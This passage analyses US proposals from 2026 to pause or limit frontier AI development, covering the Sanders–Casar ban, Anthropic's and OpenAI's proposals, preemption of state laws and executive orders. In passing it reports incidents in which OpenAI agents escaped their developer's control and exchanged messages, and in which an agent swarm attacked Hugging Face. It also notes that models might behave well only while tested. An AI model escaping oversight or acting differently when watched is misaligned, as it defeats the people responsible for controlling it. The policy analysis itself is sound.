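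Companies could lose their authorisation to operate, along with any assets and intellectual property connected with a violation. The sponsors also propose a "corporate death penalty", which would force a company to dissolve and give up its charter, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Most American companies get their charters from a state, so the courts might have to decide how much power a federal department has to cancel one.

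A government might also hesitate to dissolve a company with hundreds of millions of users, many of them businesses that rely on its models, and developers would know this. A fine that rose with revenue would be less dramatic, but officials would be more likely to impose it.

### Defining superintelligence in law

The bill carries a prison sentence of up to 20 years, so its definition of superintelligence matters a great deal. The sponsors changed that definition in the three weeks before they introduced the bill. Their summary of 3 September included AI that matched human performance or that someone could easily modify to do so. The release that accompanied the bill on 23 September, reprinted as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defined superintelligence as AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains.

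The earlier definition was close to the usual meaning of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI about as capable as a person at most mental work. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day the sponsors published the summary, and Axios reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. Under the earlier definition, his remark would have come close to admitting that OpenAI was selling a prohibited system. The later definition covers only models that do better than people, so his remark would not amount to such an admission.

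The later definition is still hard to apply because "human performance" could mean that of an average adult or that of the best specialist in each field. A model might beat the average adult at most written tasks years before it beat the best specialists, so the ban could apply much earlier under the first reading.

Whether a model beats people in most domains also depends on how the domains are divided. Suppose a tester lists eight domains and finds that a model beats people in four of them, including mathematics. The model is legal because four is only half of the total. If the tester divides mathematics into algebra, geometry and statistics, and the model beats people in all three, it now wins in six domains out of ten, and the same model is a prohibited superintelligence. The law would need a fixed list of tests, or an official with the power to write one.

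#### Danger as a second test

A system would also count as superintelligence if it had "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity", whatever its general intelligence. This part of the definition is closer to what the sponsors fear. It could include a model that designs viruses extremely well but can do little else, which a test of general ability would not cover.

Nobody can directly test whether a model could overthrow a government. Testers would have to assess its separate skills, such as hacking and persuasion, and judge what it could do by combining them. The answer would also depend on how well governments and companies could defend themselves. Two honest experts could easily disagree, and a jury might have to choose between them.

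A developer usually doesn't know exactly what a model can do until it has trained some or all of it, and by then it may already have developed a prohibited system. The recklessness requirement gives some protection, because a developer that had good reason to expect a weaker model would probably not be reckless. A developer that ignored clear signs in earlier tests might be.

#### Precursor characteristics and models already on sale

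The bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics" so that its rules apply before anyone builds superintelligence. According to Roll Call, it would ban systems with these characteristics, such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Tom's Guide describes a restriction rather than a ban, which could leave some of these systems legal under conditions. Casar also wants to halt recursive self-improvement.

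This part is the most likely to cover models already on sale. Current chatbots can deceive people in a game of bluff, or when a user asks for a convincing lie. An AI agent that rewrites its own stored instructions arguably modifies its own functions. The sponsors claim in their release that AI models can already hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI. If that is right, some existing systems have precursor characteristics, and a ban would apply to them as soon as it took effect.

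Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. But the bill could leave most ordinary software unaffected and still pause the leading general-purpose models, which people might use for medical research. To avoid this, it would need to define how much deception or help with weapons is too much. For example, a rule against guiding a novice through the steps of making a nerve agent is much easier to test than a rule against "uplift" in general.

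#### A definition based on control

Casar has also defined superintelligence more simply, as AI so powerful that "it goes beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off", as quoted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*. This differs from being better than people at most things. A chess program can beat any human player but still stops when someone closes it. OpenAI's agents got out of their developer's control in July, though few people would call them superintelligent.

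A law based on control would fit those incidents better. Congress could require developers to show, before a model goes into use, that they can detect unauthorised behaviour and shut the model down. Such a law would not need to compare models with human intelligence. But a very capable model might behave well during the test and badly later, so the test would become less reliable as models improved.

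President Trump signed an executive order that requires federal agencies to call all artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" and asks for a proposed legal definition of the term, according to Business Today's *AI is like fake news*. The order would not change what the Sanders–Casar bill prohibits, because a statute can define its own terms. But a voter who hears that Congress wants to ban superintelligence might now think it wants to ban all AI.

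### The case for stopping every company

The supporters' best argument is that a company that stops alone may lose customers and investors to rivals that carry on, so it has reason to continue even if it thinks a model is too dangerous. A law that stops every American developer at once removes much of that pressure. It also takes the decision away from people who would profit from going ahead. Casar told reporters that letting companies act on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

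The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cites the companies' own promises in support. In 2025, Meta wrote that it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if their models became too dangerous to operate safely. Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2023. The senator's office argued in September that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to back up these promises.

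That has become less true of Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and could have ended it at any time, so the delay also supports the case for a law.

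Amodei opposes a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He cites the benefits of AI and the danger of authoritarian states building it first, and thinks developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't. Casar replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." The reply is fair on one point, because under Amodei's approach the company would still decide when to stop, but it doesn't answer Amodei's claim that a pause would do more harm than good.

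Sanders' office also cites the summer's incidents, noting that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its agents had got onto the internet and were exchanging messages. This is good evidence that developers don't fully control their current models. It is weaker evidence for this particular pause, because the agents broke out during a test of existing models, and a halt to training wouldn't clearly stop a company from running the same test again. A halt would stop the company from building a more capable model before it had learned to contain the last one, which may matter more.

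Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems, said that "we shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could go extremely right or extremely wrong. Cappelletti also quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, who thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. These endorsements don't show how many of their colleagues agree.

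The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but didn't endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, called for "a more measured approach".

### Whether anyone could enforce it

Restrictions would be easiest to enforce on new frontier training, because few companies can afford it and a large run is hard to hide. Inspectors could visit the data centres, and employees could report secret runs.

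Fine-tuning is much harder to police. Anyone can download an open model and train it a little further on modest equipment. If the original model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a student who adapted it to answer history questions would seem to be breaking the pause. The penalties can apply to people outside AI companies, so the student could in theory face prison. Prosecutors would almost certainly ignore such cases, but a criminal law is badly drafted if it relies on them to ignore most violations. An exemption for small modifications, like the European Commission's one-third rule, would remove most of the problem.

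Vague definitions also weaken enforcement. American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids. A company accused of building a system that exceeds humans "across most domains" would surely raise this defence. Detailed rules from the department would help, but the ban might apply before the department had written any.

#### Agreements with other countries

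A domestic ban would not by itself stop development abroad. The bill would therefore make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, using export controls as one way to apply pressure. The new department would work on this with the State Department. Casar compares the idea with Cold War agreements. However, Congress can't make a president conclude a treaty, and in September Trump repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

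Under the bill, the United States would pause before negotiating with other countries. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory American pause before other countries had agreed to one. Pausing first could show other governments that the United States was serious, but it would also give up something American negotiators might have offered in exchange.

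On the day Sanders introduced the bill, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for a more limited agreement, saying that the United States urgently needed a deal with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Such a deal might be easier to verify, because inspectors can check a data centre's equipment and records more easily than they can decide whether a model is smarter than people. It would also help prepare for a later ban, because a government is unlikely to stop its own companies unless it can check that others have stopped theirs.

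#### Votes in the next Congress

Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to Wiblin. If every Democrat supported a reintroduced bill, it would pass the House easily but would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Overriding a veto from Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and 40 in the House.

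Concern about AI is high among supporters of both parties. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development. But a safety rule that causes some delay is much milder than a halt to all frontier training, so the poll doesn't show that a pause would be as popular.

Ansari wants the pause, regulation and the ban to top the Democratic agenda on the first day of the new Congress. Landes points out that these are separate policies. Congress could create the department and its approval system without pausing anything, or ban only systems that meet a narrow definition of superintelligence. Wiblin's proposal to make further training depend on better protection against theft might attract Republicans who oppose a general pause but want to stop the Chinese government from stealing American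 models.

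## Company proposals to limit the speed of development

AI companies also asked legislators for limits in 2026, and the most detailed proposals would slow frontier work without halting it. Anthropic had previously asked mostly for transparency and had backed the California, New York and Illinois laws. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for models to pass inspections before release, as aircraft do. The company published a framework with the same aim. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, qualified outsiders would test models, and a government agency could block or withdraw any that posed unacceptable risks. The tests would cover automated AI research as well as weapons, hacking and loss of control, because faster research could bring the other dangers sooner.

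### The employees' letter and the September essay

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for preparations for a possible slowdown. A company could make such preparations without delaying any model. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, describes the debate that followed about when slowing down would be prudent and whether to prepare for it at all. After the Hugging Face break-in, the debate expanded to include the news that OpenAI had trained models for months while the models shared what amounted to a message board.

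Amodei took up the letter's phrase in September and went further, arguing that companies should slow down now. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. There is some evidence for this. METR, an evaluator, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei also feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face, could take over the entire internet, though that forecast is hard to check.

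The essay proposed three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with much the same access as employees, as some banks do with their supervisors. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei warned that some of these agreements would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

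Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately and that six METR researchers have had access since mid-October. Evaluators can check whether a company is keeping its promises, but they don't slow development. Representative Ro Khanna said the plan "doesn't go nearly far enough" in The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). He wanted to stop self-improving AI altogether and to make companies civilly and criminally liable for what their systems do. Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could turn its models off.

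### Why Amodei rejects a full pause

Amodei opposes a pause partly because he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so a long delay could lead to more deaths.

He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models are much more informative, and he now believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. A pause could also provide that time, so his new view makes a pause look better than it did in 2023.

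Amodei's main remaining concern is that authoritarian rivals would build powerful AI first. He believes that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Spending an extra year or two on development could therefore use up the whole lead, even without a full pause. He wants to hold China back with export controls, and asked Congress to pass the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). He also wants to cut off Chinese companies' remote access to data centres and crack down on distillation. By his reasoning, the United States would have much less room to slow down if those measures failed.

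The argument about rivals doesn't apply to a pause that every country joined. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks Amodei whether he would want such a pause, and points out that he doesn't explain why he believes developers can build AI safely. Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic came to believe they can't is only useful if the company would recognise the danger in time, and the summer's incidents are a reason to doubt that it would.

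### The outline of 30 November

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines five principles for legislation. It includes no bill text and leaves many details open.

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) describes a proposal that would require developers to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally. Developers would publish reports of serious incidents but could limit sensitive details to evaluators or regulators. Government agencies, or private bodies they license, would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could then block a release, internal use or a training run if the risk were unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined administrative procedure for these decisions. Anthropic had good reason to ask for one after the government used export controls against two of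 its models in June.

The outline would also require every frontier company to have embedded evaluators and to wait before using a new model to help build its successor. Its last principle ties progress to safeguards. In September Amodei suggested either limiting compute for research into new capabilities or blocking models that passed a capability threshold without adequate protection. He now prefers the thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

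Parekh calls the powers to block training "something close to a license to train". That is accurate if a developer above a threshold needs an agency's agreement before it continues. If the developer may continue until the agency objects, the power is closer to an emergency order, except that the agency wouldn't have to show that a disaster is imminent. The outline doesn't specify which rule would apply, and the choice could make months of difference to a company waiting to start a training run.

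### What a 60- to 90-day wait would do

Of the outline's measures, the waiting period most directly limits recursive self-improvement. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement, "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company. His proposal would bar a new frontier model from working on its successor's capabilities for 60 to 90 days while people studied the model, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

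A company that finishes a new model every 120 days produces about three a year. If it could not work on the next model during a wait of 60 or 90 days, its cycle would lengthen to 180 or 210 days, and it would produce 33% or 43% fewer models a year.

In practice the company could keep working with its staff and older models during the wait, so the delay would depend on how much the new model would have sped up the work. If research goes twice as fast with the new model, the company would need 60 days with the old one to do what it could have done in 30, so it would lose 30 days. In general, the delay is w × (1 − 1/s), where w is the length of the wait and s is how many times faster the work goes with the new model.

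| Speed with the new model | Cycle with a 60-day wait | Cycle with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 130 days; 8% fewer generations a year | 135 days; 11% fewer |
| Twice as fast | 150 days; 20% fewer | 165 days; 27% fewer |
| No work possible without it | 180 days; 33% fewer | 210 days; 43% fewer |

The wait would therefore slow development very little while each model was only slightly more useful than the last, but much more as AI took over the research. If AI systems did nearly all of the research and could produce a new generation every two weeks, a 60-day wait would lengthen that cycle to as much as 74 days and cut the number of generations from 26 a year to about five. This fits Amodei's comparison of the rule to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from accelerating out of control.

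Anthropic is adopting a much shorter wait of 14 days for its own models, which would reduce the number of generations in the first example by at most 10%. Amodei argues that even this wait prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. The company may lengthen the wait.

A law similar to Anthropic's rule would need to close some gaps. The rule starts when training ends, so a company might use a half-trained model to plan its successor. The rule also exempts safety work, which is sensible, but a tool that finds errors in training code helps with both safety and capabilities. Evaluators embedded in the company could check its logs to see how staff had used the model, but they might not see enough. According to thezvi, companies have so far given evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

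### Anthropic's October draft bill

Six weeks before the outline, Politico had obtained a draft bill, much weaker than the outline, that Anthropic was showing to members of Congress. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the bill would let the Commerce Department block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The department would also need an order from a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could halt the model on its own.

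| | Framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 | Outline, 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Published policy paper | Leaked draft, not introduced | Published essay |
| Who could stop a model | A government agency | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The government, under a defined procedure |
| Grounds | Unacceptable risk | Imminent danger of mass casualties or very large damage | Unacceptable risk, or capabilities without matching safeguards |
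| Wait before a model helps build its successor | None reported | None reported | 60 to 90 days, extendable |
| State laws | Displaced on the safety functions that federal law covers | Displaced on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting | Free to go further in most areas |

A model about to design its own successor without supervision would probably not have met the draft's test, because any disaster might still be a year away. The November outline would delay such a model and let the government block it.

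An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as giving the government power to "block or deter dangerous deployments", and noted that it required testing, independent evaluation and strong security (Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*). Safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and argued that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The draft would have created a power to stop models that federal law doesn't now expressly provide, but their concern was reasonable because the draft might also have prevented officials from acting quickly under other laws, as they did against Anthropic in June. Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

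Yeni Şafak also says the draft's preemption clause contradicts Anthropic's statement in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". The two conflict only if the draft was not a strong law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already accepted "surgical" preemption of state rules on the same safety functions. Anthropic's position did change in November, when Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly be a minimum that states could exceed. He also wants companies that comply with the law to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, which partly answers Khanna.

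### OpenAI and the other developers

In September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules and proposed that developers prepare a safety case before large training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. This requirement could delay a run considerably if a regulator had to accept the safety case first, but much less if the company only had to write it.

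OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's outline, argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would focus on whether people could still monitor the models, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

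OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of the next word is on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words, so a lower number is better. Unlike training compute, perplexity would reflect gains from more efficient training methods. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it much better at predicting text, so a threshold based on perplexity alone could miss some of the most important gains. OpenAI would use it alongside other tests.

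Parekh points out that the essay specifies no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. OpenAI's September call for national rules suggests that the company would accept some enforcement, but how much is unclear. In Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calls the proposal "a high-level idea".

Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have committed to less. Common Dreams considers Amodei's outline more detailed and more explicit about limits than the proposals from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported Amodei's call to slow down. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google spoke of "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, but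 this doesn't show that it would oppose a law that also bound its rivals. Google, Meta and xAI signed the voluntary White House accord, although Meta had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice.

### Commercial advantage

Critics of Amodei's plan accuse Anthropic of trying to regulate its competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, argues that rules only rich companies can afford would let those companies "close the club behind them", in Freedom Bunker's paraphrase. Most startups would fall below the size thresholds in Anthropic's June framework, so the cost would mainly affect companies growing into serious rivals.

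The waiting period might hurt the leading company most. Anthropic's own version applies to models that advance the frontier. If a law copied it, the leader would have to wait before using its new model for research, while a rival whose new model only matched the best existing one could start immediately.

Hot Air also claims that Anthropic's associates and funders have such close ties to AI safety organisations that outside evaluators would in practice serve the company. This objection applies more to private evaluators than to government testers, and the outline allows for both. Legislators could reduce the problem by having an agency choose the evaluators and pay them from a fee on all developers.

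Le Pogam also worries that officials would have the power to shut down the industry with nobody overseeing them. Amodei's defined procedure partly addresses this, but it would need deadlines and a right of appeal. Having a judge decide, as the October draft did, would protect companies better but take longer.

### Whether the proposals are too weak

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks the proposed waits are too short and that AI progress could still accelerate dramatically. The calculation supports his view of the waits. If AI made research three times as fast and the waits reduced that speed by 43%, research would still be 1.7 times as fast as before. The capability thresholds could slow development much more, because an agency could use them to stop a model completely, but Amodei has not said where they should be set.

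Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators can't judge models case by case because nobody knows how to predict a model's dangers reliably. If regulators tried, companies might continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval". This is a serious objection to the tests and thresholds, but it has less force against a fixed waiting period, which applies whether or not anyone has found a danger.

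Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, agrees with many of Amodei's ideas but doubts that Anthropic will lobby for them. In October he had called the draft bill "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. After the November essay he pointed out that this draft was the only federal AI safety bill the company had promoted, and that it included none of the measures Amodei now recommended. He concluded that everything about Anthropic's past lobbying suggested it wanted as little democratic oversight as possible.

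That goes too far, since Anthropic backed three state laws that impose duties on it. But those laws require disclosure and audits, and Anthropic also worked to narrow California's SB 1047. Amodei says passing as much of the outline as possible will be one of his top priorities. Bullock proposes an easy test, in which someone writes the strong bill the essay describes and Anthropic then says publicly whether it supports the bill.

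## Federal efforts to limit or replace binding rules

Several federal policies would pause AI regulation rather than AI development. Since 2025, Republican leaders and the Trump administration have tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws, and the administration has asked companies for voluntary commitments in place of binding federal rules. Congress has refused to displace the state laws and the president can't displace them alone, so the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois were all still law in December 2026.

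### The ten-year moratorium on state laws

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz championed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of the Republican budget bill. The bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, so Republicans could have passed the ban without Democratic votes. The ban would probably have covered SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law, all of which governors signed later.

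Republicans were divided, however. Axios (2025) reported that some valued their own states' AI laws and disliked the risk to popular internet grants. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the moratorium (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*), but then abandoned the compromise. She told MeriTalk that it could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". The Democrat Maria Cantwell, who co-sponsored Blackburn's amendment to remove the moratorium, defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*).

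The Senate adopted the amendment removing the ban by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it. Trump signed the budget law without the ban three days later, according to Inside Privacy.

Senate opposition to preemption was weaker than the margin of the vote suggests. Cruz voted to remove his own provision, presumably because he saw it would fail. Blackburn objected to blocking state laws before Congress had passed federal ones on children's safety and privacy. Almost no senator would defend a ban on state rules with nothing to replace them, but some might accept preemption in exchange for federal safety rules, as the FRONTIER Act proposes.

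### The December 2025 order against state laws

Trump tried again on 11 December 2025 with Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He argued that the United States was in a race with adversaries and that its AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He objected to having 50 different sets of state rules, to state laws that reach beyond the state's borders, and to laws that push "ideological bias" into models. The last objection hardly applies to the frontier laws, which don't tell companies what their models may say.

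An executive order cannot repeal or suspend a state statute. Only the Constitution, an act of Congress or a federal regulation that Congress has authorised can override one, and if the state disputes the conflict, a court decides. SB 53 therefore took effect as planned, three weeks after the order. The order also creates no enforceable rights, so a company that California sued could not use it as a defence. Trump implicitly accepted these limits by telling his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress.

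The order instead directed the Attorney General to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It gave the Commerce Department until 11 March 2026 to list "onerous" state laws, including any that might violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information. That description could cover the frontier laws, which mostly require disclosure.

The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state standards. This could do the most damage to SB 53, but the commission's deadline starts to run only when the Commerce Department publishes its list. Congress gave the commission power over communications such as telephone and broadcasting, and states would surely argue that training an AI model is not communications.

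Trump told his advisers to leave some subjects out of the draft preemption law, including child safety and most rules on data-centre infrastructure. States could then still restrict data-centre construction. Such restrictions might slow AI development more than any disclosure rule.

### Lawsuits and broadband money

The administration's first court action against a state AI law was in Colorado, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. The state had passed a law requiring developers to guard against discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions about matters such as jobs and healthcare. Elon Musk's xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* sets out their arguments. xAI claimed that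 the law would violate free speech by forcing it to change its chatbot's answers, and that Colorado was regulating conduct in other states. The department argued that the law itself discriminated because it exempted systems designed to increase diversity.

Colorado repealed the law before any court ruled on these arguments. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the parties asked the judge to pause the case while legislators considered a replacement, and that the state had repealed the law by July. Colorado had already postponed the law once, so the lawsuit may have hastened a retreat that had already begun.

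The department also backed xAI against a Minnesota ban on software that makes fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September a judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. The judge didn't discuss whether the ban was likely to be unconstitutional (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). xAI appealed.

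Neither case concerned a frontier safety law. The department's discrimination argument would fail against SB 53, which doesn't treat people differently by race or sex. A developer could more easily reuse xAI's arguments, claiming that a compulsory safety framework is compelled speech or that California is regulating training runs in Texas. But the speech claim could well fail, because courts often let governments require factual disclosures from businesses.

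#### The threat to withhold funds

The order also tied money from a $42.45 billion federal rural broadband programme to states' AI laws. About $22 billion will remain after states pay for their construction projects, and states with onerous AI laws are to lose their share of that remainder "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". In March, senior House Democrats called any such condition "blatantly unlawful" because Congress had already appropriated the money (Broadband Breakfast's *Roth* (2026)).

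The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which runs the programme, said it would target only a "handful" of laws that directly affect the development and success of AI. The frontier laws fit that description better than most. The agency missed its March deadline for identifying the laws it would target. In June its head promised guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). In September the agency said more guidance was not coming soon (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026).

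The threat deterred legislators in some states even without any guidance. Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) describes Missouri legislators who hesitated over a bill on liability for AI harms because they feared losing $900 million, more than half of the state's allocation. Louisiana legislators dropped or stopped work on four bills after hearing that the White House opposed them. The threat was probably more effective because legislators couldn't tell which bills were safe. But it did not stop the states most committed to frontier rules. New York completed the RAISE Act in March, and Illinois passed its audit law in May.

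### Executive Order 14409

By spring 2026 the administration also wanted to examine powerful models before their release. Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May but withdrew it over concerns that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). He signed a similar one, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. A source told Axios that David Sacks, the former AI adviser, had kept the review voluntary and shortened it to 30 days while others pushed to make it mandatory (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026).

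The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This stops agencies from basing a licence on that section, but it doesn't bind Congress or remove powers that agencies have under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department required an export licence for two Anthropic models, which was consistent with the clause, though not with its spirit. The requirement may also make companies warier of the voluntary review, because showing officials a powerful model could lead them to restrict it.

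Under the order, the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." There is no compute threshold, so a small model with strong hacking abilities could qualify. A model that was poor at hacking would not be covered, even if it was excellent at designing biological viruses.

The other measures are mainly defensive. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies find and repair software flaws together. Other agencies must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI security tools, and the Attorney General must prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Developers and officials can also choose "trusted partners" to receive a model early, which gives defenders a short lead. For example, a hospital's software supplier could fix a flaw before criminals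 had a model that could find it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the review would have gaps if major developers declined to take part or the review period was too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order relies on existing funds and that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

### The White House accord

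On 29 September 2026, after the summer's AI agent incidents, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. Each company agrees to monitor its models for dangerous abilities during training and deployment, and to make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

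The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (ABP Live, *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*). The accord sets no common testing method and appoints no auditor. Published accounts mention no duty to delay a model that does badly in an audit.

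The accord could still add outside oversight if the companies keep to it. SB 53 only requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, while the accord commits it to having one. Meta, which refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, has now accepted an outside check of its controls. A signatory could make the commitment enforceable by writing it into its SB 53 framework. Amazon and Microsoft signed the EU's code but not the accord.

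### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Lau and colleagues give margins of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Both majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

An exit poll in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes outside certain local races, but thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* warns, however, that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election cycle. That warning seems justified for any bill Trump dislikes, because although Democrats will choose which bills get hearings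 and votes, he keeps his veto until January 2029.

They will have more influence over spending. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026) notes that the election doesn't rescind the executive orders, but Congress decides what agencies can spend money on. It could, for example, forbid the Justice Department to spend anything on suing states over AI laws. Trump could veto that too, but vetoing a major spending bill might shut down part of the government.

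#### The lame-duck session

The outgoing Congress sits in a lame-duck session until 3 January. In October the Kentucky Republican Brett Guthrie hoped to pass a bipartisan AI bill during the session, while the Democrat Ted Lieu doubted that a comprehensive package could pass (MeriTalk). By early December, limits on chip exports, which would slow Chinese developers but not American ones, had the best prospects. The House leaders of both parties supported adding them to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

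#### Who will write the bills

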